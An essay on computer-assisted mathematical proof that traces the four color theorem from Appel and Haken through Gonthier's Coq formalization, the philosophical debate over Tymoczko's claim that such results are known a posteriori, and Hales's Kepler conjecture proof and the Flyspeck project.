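According to Appel and Haken, the journal's referees checked the discharging from their complete notes and the reducibility with an independent program. Appel and Haken thought a person could go through the discharging in a couple of months. Steinberger (2009), however, calls the task immense in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* and writes that apparently nobody has ever fully checked it independently. If so, the referees checked less than Appel and Haken's account suggests, or relied heavily on the notes.

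The published material was hard to read because it came with 450 pages of supplement on microfiche. *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023), a blog post in memory of Haken, mentions typos and redundancies in the first preprint and a gap that Haken had to repair. Within a few years, Ulrich Schmidt, at the technical university in Aachen, found an error in the discharging procedure. Appel and Haken corrected it and published a revised version in 1989, according to Celebratio Mathematica.

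The method makes repairs like this fairly easy. If a configuration on the list had turned out not to be reducible, Appel and Haken could have moved the charge elsewhere and used another configuration instead. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls Haken telling him this privately, and compares the proof to a bridge built stronger than it needs to be. This is a good reason to expect any further mistake to be local, but the proof still needs checking, because a proof with an unrepaired mistake is incomplete.

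### The 1997 proof

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true. They began to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up, because to check the reducibility alone they would have had to write programs and type in descriptions of more than 1,400 graphs by hand. They decided it would be "easier, and more fun" to make their own proof, which took them a year and appeared in full in 1997.

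In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues kept the plan of an unavoidable set of reducible configurations but cut the set to 633 and the discharging rules from 487 to 32. They also avoided two complications. Some of Appel and Haken's configurations could wrap around and meet themselves in a graph, but in the new proof they never had to look far enough from a vertex for that to happen. Replacing a patch with a smaller one can also join a vertex to itself, which makes coloring impossible, so they used only replacements simple enough to make this easy to rule out.

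The new team still needed a computer to check reducibility, which took about three hours on a workstation of the time. A person could in principle check the discharging, but its main part runs to about 13,000 lines, many of which take some thought. Steinberger judges that checking it by hand is as tedious as checking Appel and Haken's. But the new team wrote these lines in a form that a program can read, and a computer checks them in about twenty minutes, which leaves less of the proof for people to check.

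Robertson and colleagues admitted they had not proved that their compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) or their hardware was free of faults. But they argued that a fault giving the same wrong answer on every computer and compiler was far less likely than a human slip in the same amount of case-checking. That argument is convincing, but it doesn't cover bugs in their own code. To guard against those, they wrote two programs independently and compared the intermediate numbers that both computed. They also conceded that a program is much harder to verify than a written proof of the same length.

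### How mathematicians received the proofs

Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, contrasts the applause for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the silence that greeted Appel and Haken. Lipton recalls a warmer reception at Yale, where Haken spoke to a full room. When somebody asked what kind of computer he had used, Haken replied that he did not know, but that it was blue, and the audience laughed.

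Some mathematicians doubted that the result was reliable. Ellen Gethner, a mathematician at the University of Colorado, Denver, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what would happen if a surge of electricity made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. Calude reports that Paul Halmos considered a computer proof as credible as a reputable fortune teller, and that Pierre Deligne, a Fields Medalist, said he believed a proof if he understood it.

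A second computer run can answer a worry about electricity, but it doesn't answer Deligne's objection. Halmos also complained that "we don't learn anything from the proof", and Calude quotes a mathematician who feared that nobody first-rate would now work on the problem, so a decent proof might never come. People have kept trying ever since, so the fear was mistaken at least about the work.

Appel and Haken thought that the resistance came mainly from mathematicians educated before fast computers. They replied that checking by hand is best for short, theoretical proofs but not for long, routine calculations, where people make mistakes too. Some of their opponents' caution was reasonable, however. In 1996 Robertson and colleagues wrote that mathematicians had still not fully accepted the 1976 proof, and they were more disturbed that nobody had completely checked the part done by hand than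 by the use of a computer.

According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians accepted the 1997 proof immediately. By then computers were more familiar, and the proof was simpler and came with programs that anyone could run. In 2005 Gonthier completed a formal proof based on the 1997 one. Philosophers discussed Tymoczko's claim that the theorem is known only with the help of experience, a claim that does not depend on whether the program had bugs.

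### Whether a proof without a computer exists

Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) state in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* that all correct proofs of the theorem so far use a computer to check finite cases that people could not check reliably, and that their own proof relies on it more heavily than the earlier ones. They wanted a faster way to color graphs. The older proofs guarantee only one reducible configuration in a graph, so a program has to find one, remove it and search again, which takes about n² steps for n vertices. The new proof guarantees many that do not touch one another, so a program can remove them together, which reduces the number of steps to about n log n.

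This took more than 8,200 configurations, and no person needs to look at any of them. Programs also cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighborhoods by sorting them into groups, and they run all the checks in a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues say they used a computer wherever the code for a case analysis was easier to understand than the analysis written out by hand. This seems sensible, and it means readers of the proof study algorithms instead of maps.

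This method may never yield a proof short enough to read. Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map in which no configuration with a ring of eleven or fewer vertices is reducible. Any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must therefore include one with a ring of at least twelve vertices, and a ring of twelve has 22,144 colorings. Appel and Haken suspected that a ring of fourteen was necessary. A readable proof would probably need a better way to show that a configuration is reducible, or a different plan.

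*A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) gives a new, more conceptual proof that the Birkhoff diamond is reducible, and proposes to treat the other 632 configurations of the 1997 proof in the same way. The theorem is already known to be true, but such proofs might explain why the configurations are reducible. A similar proof for a single vertex of degree 5 would complete Kempe's original argument, though no one has found one.

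People also keep claiming complete proofs without a computer. *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* (Ding, 2025) is a recent example. In a version of their paper dated after Ding's, Inoue and colleagues state that every correct proof uses a computer. I don't expect a claim like Ding's to hold up, given how many have failed since Kempe's. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six people behind the new proof, still wants a proof without a computer and told Quanta Magazine that he will never stop thinking about it.

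## Whether a computer proof gives a priori knowledge

Tymoczko made his case in the *Journal of Philosophy* in February 1979. The logicians Georg Kreisel and Hao Wang had commented on the four color proof two years earlier, but Secco and Pereira note that every later discussion of computers in mathematics reacts to some part of Tymoczko's argument. It has four premises:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is surveyable, and anyone who surveys it comes to know the theorem a priori.
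2. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof, because nobody could go through the computer's tests of reducibility.
3. Mathematicians accept the theorem as proved all the same.
4. They accept the computer's part because they think the machine and the program are reliable, and they can know that only from experience.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians have changed what they mean by "proof" and that the four color theorem is the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori.

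The first three premises support only the conclusion about the word "proof". If proofs used to be surveyable and mathematicians now accept one that is not, they must be using the word more broadly than before. The fourth premise brings in experience. Tymoczko described the 1976 argument as a traditional proof with a gap, which a well-planned experiment fills. Mathematicians can know a priori that the theorem is true if every configuration on Appel and Haken's list is reducible. But they believe that the configurations are reducible because of a computer's output, and a conclusion that depends on an empirical premise is itself empirical. Similarly, anyone can work out by reasoning alone that among thirteen people at least two share a birth month, but to know that two people in a particular room share one, someone has to count the people.

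One could object that the missing steps exist whether or not anyone reads them, since mathematicians believe the whole argument could be turned into a formal proof. Tymoczko answered that they believed this because of the computer run, so the belief gave them no independent reason to trust the run.

### The Martian mathematician

Tymoczko illustrated the fourth premise with a story, which Womack retells. Simon is a genius among the mathematicians on Mars. He proves many theorems that others have also proved, and some that nobody else can prove. When an argument is very long, he writes only that he has verified it. Other Martians can only sometimes reconstruct what he did. Because his record is so good, they begin to use his results in their own proofs and give "Simon says" as the justification.

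According to Tymoczko, "Simon says" and "by computer" work alike, because in both cases the reader must accept a step on authority. If we accept "by computer" but not "Simon says", it must be because we have better evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence cannot be a surveyable proof.

Womack replies that people know how computers work, while nobody has any idea how Simon gets his results. Tymoczko conceded this, and it makes a practical difference. Appel described what he called an easily replicable proof, which gives the reader a copy of the program, a way to verify the inputs, and output indicating that the program ran to its end. A reader who still has doubts can write another program. Simon's colleagues cannot check his results in any such way, because he has given them no procedure to repeat.

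So a computer is in a better position than Simon, but that alone does not refute Tymoczko. He could say that people have much better evidence about computers, but that it still comes from engineering and testing. For a difference in kind, the story has to change. Suppose Simon published an exact procedure that any patient Martian could follow, and only applied it faster than they could. His colleagues would then rely on him as a clerk, because they understood what he was doing, even if he had no track record. Tymoczko and Burge mainly disagree about whether that understanding makes reliance on a machine something other than reliance on evidence.

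Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with a proof so long that nobody can follow more than its outline. He doubted that mathematicians would have enough faith in computers to give up arithmetic. Womack answers that they would be just as skeptical of a traditional proof. They surely would be at first, but they could read the traditional proof until they found a mistake or ran out of objections, whereas with the supercomputer's proof they could only run more programs.

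### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

Teller attacked the first premise, objecting that Tymoczko confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He pointed out that the means of checking have always changed. Mathematicians have used pencil and paper, tables of logarithms, slide rules and calculators, and nobody thought that a new aid produced a new concept of proof. Womack adds that Tymoczko allows pencil and paper but never explains why a computer is different.

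Teller also argued that a computation is not an experiment. Somebody who repeats a proof about numbers must get the same result, unless they use a wrong method or make a slip, whereas somebody who measures the charge of an electron twice need not. But the charge of an electron is constant, so two measurements without any error must agree too. Teller had a stronger argument that a meter reading is a fact about a particular place and time, and a theorem is not. However, this distinguishes what people know, while Tymoczko's claim concerns how they know it. For example, a shopper who reads on a pocket calculator that 37 × 43 = 1,591 learns a timeless fact by looking at a display.

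Buechner (2017), in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, calls the dispute between Teller and Tymoczko a stalemate. He relies on the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that nobody can draw a sharp line between the beliefs that fix a word's meaning and other beliefs about the same things. If so, no fact settles whether surveyability is essential to proof or only usual, and we have to ask which view fits better with everything else we believe. Around 1980 mathematicians had too little experience of computer proofs to judge this. They now have much more and call the 1997 proof of the four color theorem a proof without qualification, which favors Teller.

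Tymoczko could accept Teller's use of the word "proof" and restate his first premise as a claim about knowledge: before 1976, when mathematicians knew a theorem by proof, people had followed the reasoning, even if they sometimes shared the work. His other premises would not change, and people would still know the four-color theorem a posteriori. But he would have to give up the conclusion that the concept of proof has changed.

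In his reply, as Secco and Pereira report, Swart divided a proof by exhaustion into three parts. The mathematician shows that the theorem holds if every case in a certain set has a certain property, lists the whole set, and confirms that each case has the property. The proof that no square ends in 7 has these parts, with the ten digits as its cases, and so does Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four color theorem, with configurations as its cases. Swart argued that if the four color proof explains nothing, no proof by exhaustion does. This makes it hard to hold that the 1976 proof is a new kind of argument. Tymoczko could agree that the two proofs have the same form but point out that nobody has ever done the last part in their head for 1,482 configurations, as anybody can for ten digits.

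Israel Krakowski attacked the second premise instead. He argued that the four color proof has been surveyed, because the computer went through the lemma step by step, and that people can therefore know the theorem a priori. Tymoczko replied that admitting computers to the American Mathematical Society would not solve the problem, and that they are better regarded as tools than as colleagues. Tymoczko's position is stronger, because surveying a proof is supposed to give knowledge to the person who does it. Krakowski still has to explain what entitles a mathematician to believe the computer's printout.

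### Calculation in ordinary proofs

Tymoczko's example of a theorem that people know a priori is that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. If the numbers from 1 to 50 are written in a row, with the numbers from 100 down to 51 under them, each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Tymoczko thought a proof like this contains everything a reader needs to be convinced.

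Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker disagreed with Tymoczko in 1980. In Womack's account, they held that anyone who relies on the calculation of Gauss's sum must be certain that the method is sound, that the instructions are a correct version of it, that they carried them out correctly, and that the answer they report is the one they got. Tymoczko had said that people must rely on the same kinds of things with the computer. If relying on them makes the four color theorem empirical, Gauss's sum is empirical too.

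Buechner quotes the dilemma that Detlefsen and Luker drew from this. If we reject Tymoczko's reasoning, he has no argument that the four color proof is empirical. If we accept it, every proof that contains a calculation is partly empirical, and the four color theorem is not new in this respect. Detlefsen and Luker took the second option. They regarded calculation as the physical activity of manipulating marks according to rules, which requires no insight into what the marks stand for. So they accepted Tymoczko's fourth premise but rejected the claim in his first premise that surveying a proof always yields a priori knowledge.

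They also pointed to computer proofs older than Appel and Haken's. In 1969 Elsie Cerutti and Philip Davis published a computer proof of a theorem of Pappus. If three points on one line are joined crosswise to three points on another, the three places where the joining lines meet lie on a straight line. Cerutti and Davis wrote the points as coordinates and had a program work out an expression that is zero exactly when the three meeting places line up. The expression had 3,072 terms before simplification. After four and a half minutes the computer printed "DE = 0", which proved the theorem. They asked what would follow if a programmer had simply told the machine to print that line out of annoyance. Tymoczko could reply that the theorem already had an ordinary proof, so nobody's knowledge of it depended on the printout. This reply defends his claim that the four color theorem was the first of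 its kind, but only against this example.

He has a different and reasonable answer to the more general objection. Some things have to go right for a person to reason well, but they are not among the person's reasons. Someone who adds up Gauss's columns needs a working brain, but "my brain is working" is not a step in the proof. They can see why every column gives the same total, since each move to the right adds 1 to the upper number and takes 1 from the lower. The computer's users cannot see anything comparable. As Daniel Cohen complained in 1991, the entire output of Appel and Haken's machine was "a sequence of yeses". To conclude from a yes that a configuration is reducible, a reader has to believe that the program was correct and that the machine ran it as written, so those beliefs are among the reader's reasons.

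The answer works well for short calculations but less well for long ones. Somebody who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 performs 99 additions and remembers hardly any of them afterward. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm concluded that when a demonstration is so long that we must rely on memory, we do not strictly know its conclusion a priori. If Chisholm was right, Tymoczko was right that we do not know the four color theorem a priori, but wrong to think that long proofs people have surveyed are different. If Chisholm was wrong, we can rely on memory and still know a theorem a priori, and Tymoczko has to explain why we cannot rely on a printout in the same way. Tymoczko admitted that traditional proofs depend on many empirical factors, and claimed only that computers offer different guarantees. Womack considers this a difference of degree, not of kind.

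Margarita Levin raised a similar objection to Tymoczko's argument with an imaginary case in which the whole population of China shares the calculations for a proof, so no single person could survey the result. If Tymoczko counts it as a traditional proof, the four color proof differs from it only in the number of calculations and in who performs them. If he does not, his point is not about computers, and he may have to reclassify many traditional proofs as experiments. He would do best to accept that computers are not essential to his argument. In Levin's case, though, somebody who could have objected works through each step, and the others rely on that person's word. This makes it more like the classification of finite simple groups than like the four color proof.

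Detlefsen and Luker thought the real novelty was a different use of computers, Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number n is prime. If n is prime, every number between 1 and n passes the test, and if it is not, at least half of them fail. So if n is not prime, the chance that 50 randomly chosen numbers all pass is at most 1 in 2⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion. Detlefsen and Luker were willing to accept such results as proofs. Womack replies that they would change the concept of proof, because a doubt remains even if the program is perfect and the machine never fails. Appel and Haken's program leaves no such doubt, since the configurations are reducible if it ran correctly.

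### Relying on a computer as we rely on memory

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued against the fourth premise. He agreed that computers are physical machines that can fail, but denied that people who rely on one must therefore have evidence of its reliability among their reasons for believing its results. Duede and Davey set out and defend his argument in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

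The argument starts with a mathematician who, halfway through a proof, remembers proving a lemma that morning and goes on. In Burge's view, she infers the next step from the reasoning she remembers. She is not experimenting on her brain, and the fact that she remembers the reasoning is not a premise. If it were, Duede and Davey remark, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories. She may rely on her memory without testing it first, until she has a reason to doubt it, and her justification stays a priori even though her memory can be mistaken.

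Burge had already made a similar argument about testimony. He held that when we learn something from another person, hearing or reading the words only gives us access to what the person says and is no part of our reason for believing it. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes his term for such processes, "purely preservative", which means that they keep a belief and its justification available without adding any justification of their own. Christensen and Kornblith (1997) call the comparison between testimony and memory "surprising and provocative".

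Burge calls memory, and eyesight when we use it to read a proof, "rational resources". A thermometer is not one, because a person who trusts a thermometer is doing more than reasoning. A computer belongs with memory if it carries out reasoning that its users understand, which Duede and Davey call mathematical transparency. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case the computer was on and what it was doing with it. (Duede and Davey describe the task as coloring 1,834 graphs. It was actually testing configurations for reducibility, but the point holds for either task.) On this view, Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from reasoning the computer had done for them, without using "computers are reliable" as a premise. They did have to test the machine and the program, but only to establish that the device performed this reasoning.

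This also gives Burge an answer to the story of Simon. Nobody understands how Simon reasons, so the other Martians can have only inductive grounds for believing him, based on his record. Duede and Davey agree, and deny that such grounds give mathematical knowledge. They think neural networks fail the same condition.

Michael Resnik remarked in 1989 that probably nobody involved in the four color computation knew all the mathematics, electronics, chemistry and physics needed to explain why its result is good evidence. Tymoczko might have taken this as support for his position, but it does little to weaken Burge's, since hardly any mathematician could explain how memory works either.

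One of Buechner's objections is that Burge's account makes Gettier cases too easy to come by. In these cases, named after Edmund Gettier, a person's belief is justified and true, but true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. On Burge's account, people would be in this position if the theorem were true but the program contained a fallacy. But Gettier cases arise wherever a justification can fail, including in proofs that people have surveyed. From 1879 to 1890, Kempe's readers believed the four color theorem, which is true, because of a published argument that looked sound but was not.

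Another of Buechner's objections comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. A machine that prints 4 when given 2 may be squaring the number correctly, or breaking down while computing some other function. Its physical behavior cannot show which, because a breakdown is physical behavior too. Users therefore have to decide what the machine is supposed to compute before they can call its output correct. Buechner regards this as the kind of complex theorizing that Burge himself says must be absent if reliance on a machine is to stay a priori. But Kripke's book applies the same reasoning to people, asking what makes it true that somebody who has always answered sums correctly was adding. If the objection succeeds, it counts against calculation by hand as much as calculation by machine.

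Tymoczko could reply more strongly that the computer did not preserve a justification anyone already had. Memory preserves a justification that a mathematician had earlier, and testimony passes on the speaker's own. But nobody ever had an a priori justification for believing that the larger configurations are reducible. Appel, Haken and Koch had one for their method, and the computer then applied the method to cases whose outcome none of them knew. Burge must therefore hold that a computer can produce a justification that no person has had before, and the comparison with memory does not support that.

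Tymoczko could also question whether users are ever free of reasons for doubt. Programmers know that ordinary software has about one bug per hundred lines, which is a reason to doubt any long, untested program. The referees of the 1976 proof checked the reducibility results with an independent program, and Robertson and colleagues wrote two programs for their own proof. A defender of Burge can say that these precautions only removed an obstacle to justification. If a colleague tells a reader that a proof contains a mistake, and then admits to having confused it with another paper, the reader's original justification is restored. But that reader can still go back to the proof, while the users of the programs have two outputs and are convinced by their agreement.

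This reply seems right about the 1976 proof. People who relied on the proof had to judge how likely two programs were to go wrong in the same way, which depends on the programs and the people who write them.

### Searching for a proof and checking it

Arkoudas and Bringsjord also attacked the fourth premise, but with a different argument, and they found Burge's view of testimony implausible on its face. In 2007 they argued that the debate had confused finding a proof with checking one. People may find a proof by any means, including guesswork and buggy programs, because only the check matters for whether they are justified in believing the theorem.

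The distinction disposes of one of Tymoczko's reasons for comparing the four color proof to an experiment. He pointed out that Appel and Haken needed some reason to expect their computation to finish. They had a probabilistic argument, based on the ratio between the number of vertices in a configuration and the size of its ring, that rings of 17 or fewer would be enough and that 14 or fewer probably would be too. If the smallest possible limit had been 20, the work would not have been feasible. This resembles how a scientist decides whether an experiment is worth the money. But the estimate is not part of the proof, and if Appel and Haken had chosen the number 14 by rolling dice, their finished list would have been just as good.

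Arkoudas and Bringsjord found the distinction more useful when a computer produces a complete formal proof. Their example was the formal proof of the four color theorem that Gonthier finished in 2005. Someone relying on such a proof need not trust the custom programs that helped find it, because a proof checker checks every step. They have to trust only the checker, which is small, simple, and the same for every theorem. If they also worry about the hardware, engineers could verify a single simple device built to run the checker. Arkoudas and Bringsjord concluded that such a proof justifies belief in much the same way as a surveyable one, and that we can sensibly call the justification a priori.

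This greatly reduces what people have to trust, and it answers the worry about custom software, which was the most serious one in practice. Tymoczko could still say that something empirical remains. A person can survey a small checker and know a priori that it accepts only valid proofs, but to know that it accepted this particular proof, they have to rely on a physical run of the checker. Likewise, in the birth-month example, we can establish the general truth by thinking, but somebody still has to count the people in the room. Arkoudas and Bringsjord's argument also doesn't apply to the 1976 proof, because Appel and Haken's programs left no formal proof to check.

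### What remains of the argument

The first premise is the weakest, since mathematicians have come to use the word "proof" as Teller did. The claim that computers changed the concept of proof fails with it. The word "first" is also doubtful, because long hand calculations came earlier.

The fourth premise has held up better. Burge showed that relying on something physical does not automatically make knowledge empirical. Otherwise, Chisholm's argument about memory would make most of mathematics empirical. But Burge's argument does not cover cases where users have reasons for doubt and answer them with evidence about programs and machines.

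Tymoczko thought that the four color theorem forces us to abandon or modify four common beliefs: that we know all mathematical theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that mathematicians rely on proofs alone and never on experiments, and that theorems are more certain than any result in natural science. The belief that mathematics has no empirical content survives, because the theorem would be about planar graphs even if everybody had learned it from a machine.

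Mistakes in ordinary proofs had already cast doubt on the belief about certainty, and computers do not clearly make matters worse. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty distrusted the computer and younger ones distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculations. According to Secco and Pereira, the philosopher Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established only by a big computation is known a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof may be more trustworthy than a person's. Whether knowledge is a priori is a separate question from how certain it is, and Tymoczko tended to confuse the two.

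The other two beliefs are false if the fourth premise is true, at least for the people who relied on the 1976 proof. The five color theorem has a proof that anyone can follow, and Womack finds it odd that people should know a priori that five colors are enough but only a posteriori that four are. The oddity disappears if we apply "a priori" and "a posteriori" to a person's justification and not to the theorem. One person can work out 37 × 43 by hand while another reads the answer from a display, and both learn the same fact. Tymoczko thought it unlikely that anyone would ever come to know the four color theorem a priori. If somebody finds a proof short enough to survey, its readers will know the theorem a priori, even though Appel and Haken needed a machine to know it.

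## Formal proof and the Kepler conjecture

The formal proofs that Arkoudas and Bringsjord had in mind take a great deal of work, and few mathematicians have had a pressing reason to write one. Thomas Hales had such a reason after the referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up trying to verify it.

### The conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote a booklet on why snowflakes have six sides, in which he asserted that the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges is the tightest way to pack equal balls. It fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Each flat layer rests in the hollows of the one below, and since there are two sets of hollows, infinitely many stackings have the same density. The conjecture is only that no packing is denser.

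Gauss proved this for packings whose centers form a regular lattice. Irregular packings are harder because some are denser than the grocer's pile in places. A ball's Voronoi cell is the region of points closer to its center than to any other ball's center. If the balls have radius 1, every cell in the grocer's pile has volume √32, about 5.66, and the ball takes up 4.19 of that, or 74 percent. But twelve balls can surround another so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller, and the ball fills about 75.5 percent of it. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so higher density in one place means lower density nearby, and a proof has to show that the loss always cancels the gain.

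László Fejes Tóth, a Hungarian geometer, proposed in 1953 averaging over groups of up to 13 cells, which would reduce a question about infinitely many balls to one about a few. In 1964 he suggested that computers might eventually do the calculation. Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley published a proof in 1993, but Hales found counterexamples to parts of it, and the specialists sided with Hales.

### The 1998 proof

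Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced their proof in August 1998. Hales outlines it in *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture*. They built a geometric object called a decomposition star around each ball, which depends only on the balls whose centers lie within distance 4 of that ball's center. A formula gives each star a score, measured in a unit in which the stars of the grocer's pile score exactly 8. If no star can score more than 8, the conjecture follows.

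Suppose some star did. Its graph has a point for every ball whose center is within 2.51 of the star's own center, and lines joining points whose balls are close together. The graph is planar, like those in the four color theorem. Hales proved that the graph of any such star must meet a list of conditions, and he called graphs that meet them tame. A program generated every tame graph, more than 5,000 in all.

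Two of these graphs belong to the grocer's pile and its nearest relative, and Hales proved directly that their stars never score above 8. Another, from an arrangement with a ball at each pole and two rings of five between them, was so difficult that Ferguson spent his thesis on it. For the rest, Hales and Ferguson used linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear conditions, in which unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added.

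Computers solve linear problems quickly, but the conditions on distances and angles between balls are not linear. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, use a toy example to show how to replace such conditions with linear ones. Suppose a number x must satisfy both x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with y gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible because x + y is at least 6. The linear conditions drop the requirement that y = x², so they are easier to satisfy, and if they have no solution, neither do the original ones. Where the linear conditions did have a solution, the programs divided the case into smaller ones and tried again.

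Somebody still has to prove facts such as y ≥ 4. The Kepler proof needs many of them, with up to six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. Checking sample values doesn't prove anything about the values in between, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers and always rounds outward. For example, suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Since x lies between 1 and 2 and arctan x between 0.78 and 1.11, the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. That range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the claim. A better method starts from the value at 1.5, about 0.517, and uses bounds on the slope and its rate of change to show that the function differs from this value by at most 0.409, so it never falls below 0.108. When a bound like this is still too loose, the program halves the range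 and repeats the calculation on each half.

Hales and Ferguson each wrote a program for these inequalities and compared the two. The whole proof had about 300 pages of text and, according to *The Proof Is in the Packing* in *American Scientist*, roughly 100,000 computer calculations.

### Ninety-nine percent certain

An editor of the *Annals of Mathematics* invited Hales to submit the proof, and the journal assigned it to twelve referees, led by László's son Gábor Fejes Tóth, instead of the usual one to three. They held a long-running seminar on the proof and checked many individual claims, some of which took weeks to understand, and found Hales right every time. After about four years they gave up, according to Mackenzie's *What in the Name of Euclid Is Going On Here?* (2005). They were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct but could not vouch for the computer calculations. The editor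 wrote to Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

Referees normally report that a proof is correct or point to the step that fails. These referees found no faulty step but still would not call the proof correct. Their figure of 99 percent expressed how confident they felt, and it is hard to say what would have justified 99 rather than 95.

The referees' successful checks supported the proof less than one might think. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, 50 of which are wrong, and referees check 300 steps at random. The chance that they find no mistake is more than one in five. Spot checks can show that an author is careful and that the plan is sensible, but a proof needs every step to be right.

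The journal first meant to print a warning with the paper, but dropped the warning, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014). It published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. Hales had already lost patience and, in January 2003, had announced a project to replace the referees with a formal proof. He named it Flyspeck, after the initials F, P and K.

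### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A person working with a proof assistant sees a statement to prove, called the goal, and types a command called a tactic. The tactic might split the goal into cases, carry out a calculation or apply a theorem from the library. The program then shows what is left to prove, and when nothing is left, the proof is finished.

The kernel checks every elementary inference behind a tactic. HOL Light, the proof assistant Hales chose, has ten rules of inference, three axioms, and a kernel of fewer than 500 lines of code. Theorems have their own data type, and only the kernel can create anything of that type, so a tactic with a bug may crash or run forever but cannot produce a false theorem. Hundreds of people can therefore contribute tactics that nobody else needs to check.

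The steps are very small. HOL Light's ten rules do not include one for reversing an equation, so the system has to derive b = a from a = b using the rules that Hales listed in his 2008 article. HOL Light treats equality as a function, and (a =) is the function that is true of a thing exactly when a equals it.

1. a = b, by assumption.
2. (=) = (=), because everything equals itself.
3. (a =) = (b =), from lines 2 and 1, because equal functions applied to equal things give equal results.
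4. a = a, because everything equals itself.
5. (a = a) = (b = a), from lines 3 and 4, by the rule used for line 3.
6. b = a, from lines 5 and 4, because when two statements are equal and one holds, so does the other.

Checking these lines takes patience but no insight, and real proofs require far more patience than people have. To prove that 2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴, a user types the equation, and a procedure generates the inferences. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture contains billions of inferences, according to the mailing-list notice of its completion.

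### Gonthier's proof of the four color theorem

Coq, now called Rocq, handles long calculations another way. Its kernel does them while checking the proof, so the proof contains no record of them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré remarked that people just check 2 + 2 = 4 rather than prove it. Coq's kernel likewise works out 2 + 2, gets 4, and is left with 4 = 4, which holds because everything equals itself.

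Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, used this to handle the 633 configurations of the 1997 proof. He wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and he proved in Coq that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. For each configuration, the formal proof cites this theorem and has the kernel run the program. For a configuration with a ring of fourteen vertices, a run covers about 20 million cases. Like Appel and Haken's computer, the program only answers yes for each configuration, but Gonthier's theorem shows that those answers are correct.

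Gonthier had planned in 2000 to verify only part of the 1997 code. He succeeded, but a program can be correct and still not do what the written argument needs. He saw no way to settle this except to formalize the written argument as well, which he completed in 2005. The reducibility part, which had worried mathematicians since 1976, took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory, which they had thought they could check by eye, took a few years. Ordinary accounts of the theorem rely on pictures, so Gonthier had to define things as simple as the next edge on the left.

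After 2005 nobody needed to trust the 13,000 lines of discharging, the reducibility programs or the comparison between two versions of them. They still had to trust Coq's kernel, the machine it ran on, and the statement of the theorem. Gonthier also made the statement easier to check. His first version was about hypermaps, which encode maps as arrangements of finitely many points, and a skeptic would have had to read about 5,000 lines of definitions to be sure that it meant what it should. He then proved a version about regions of the ordinary plane, which rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

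Graph theorists were slow to accept this. All those Mackenzie contacted either had not heard of the work or remained skeptical. Bojan Mohar of the University of Ljubljana did not seriously doubt that the computers had worked properly, but he could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the human proof correctly. This worry is mostly misplaced, because if Gonthier had misread the 1997 proof and still produced something that the kernel accepted, he would have found a different proof of the same theorem. A mistranslation could matter only in the statement of the theorem, whose 140 lines Mohar could have read.

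### Flyspeck

Hales had estimated that the project would take twenty work-years, which was about right. Volunteers and students worked on it in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, among other places, and the published account has 22 authors. They finished on 10 August 2014, with about half a million lines of proof scripts. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that an AI system at Anthropic has since written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

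Hales and his colleagues did not formalize the 1998 proof. When it was written out more carefully, its text grew to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 the French mathematician Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which made the text much shorter and the computer's share longer, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. The formal proof therefore verifies the theorem, but Hales and his colleagues say plainly that they have not verified the original proof or its code.

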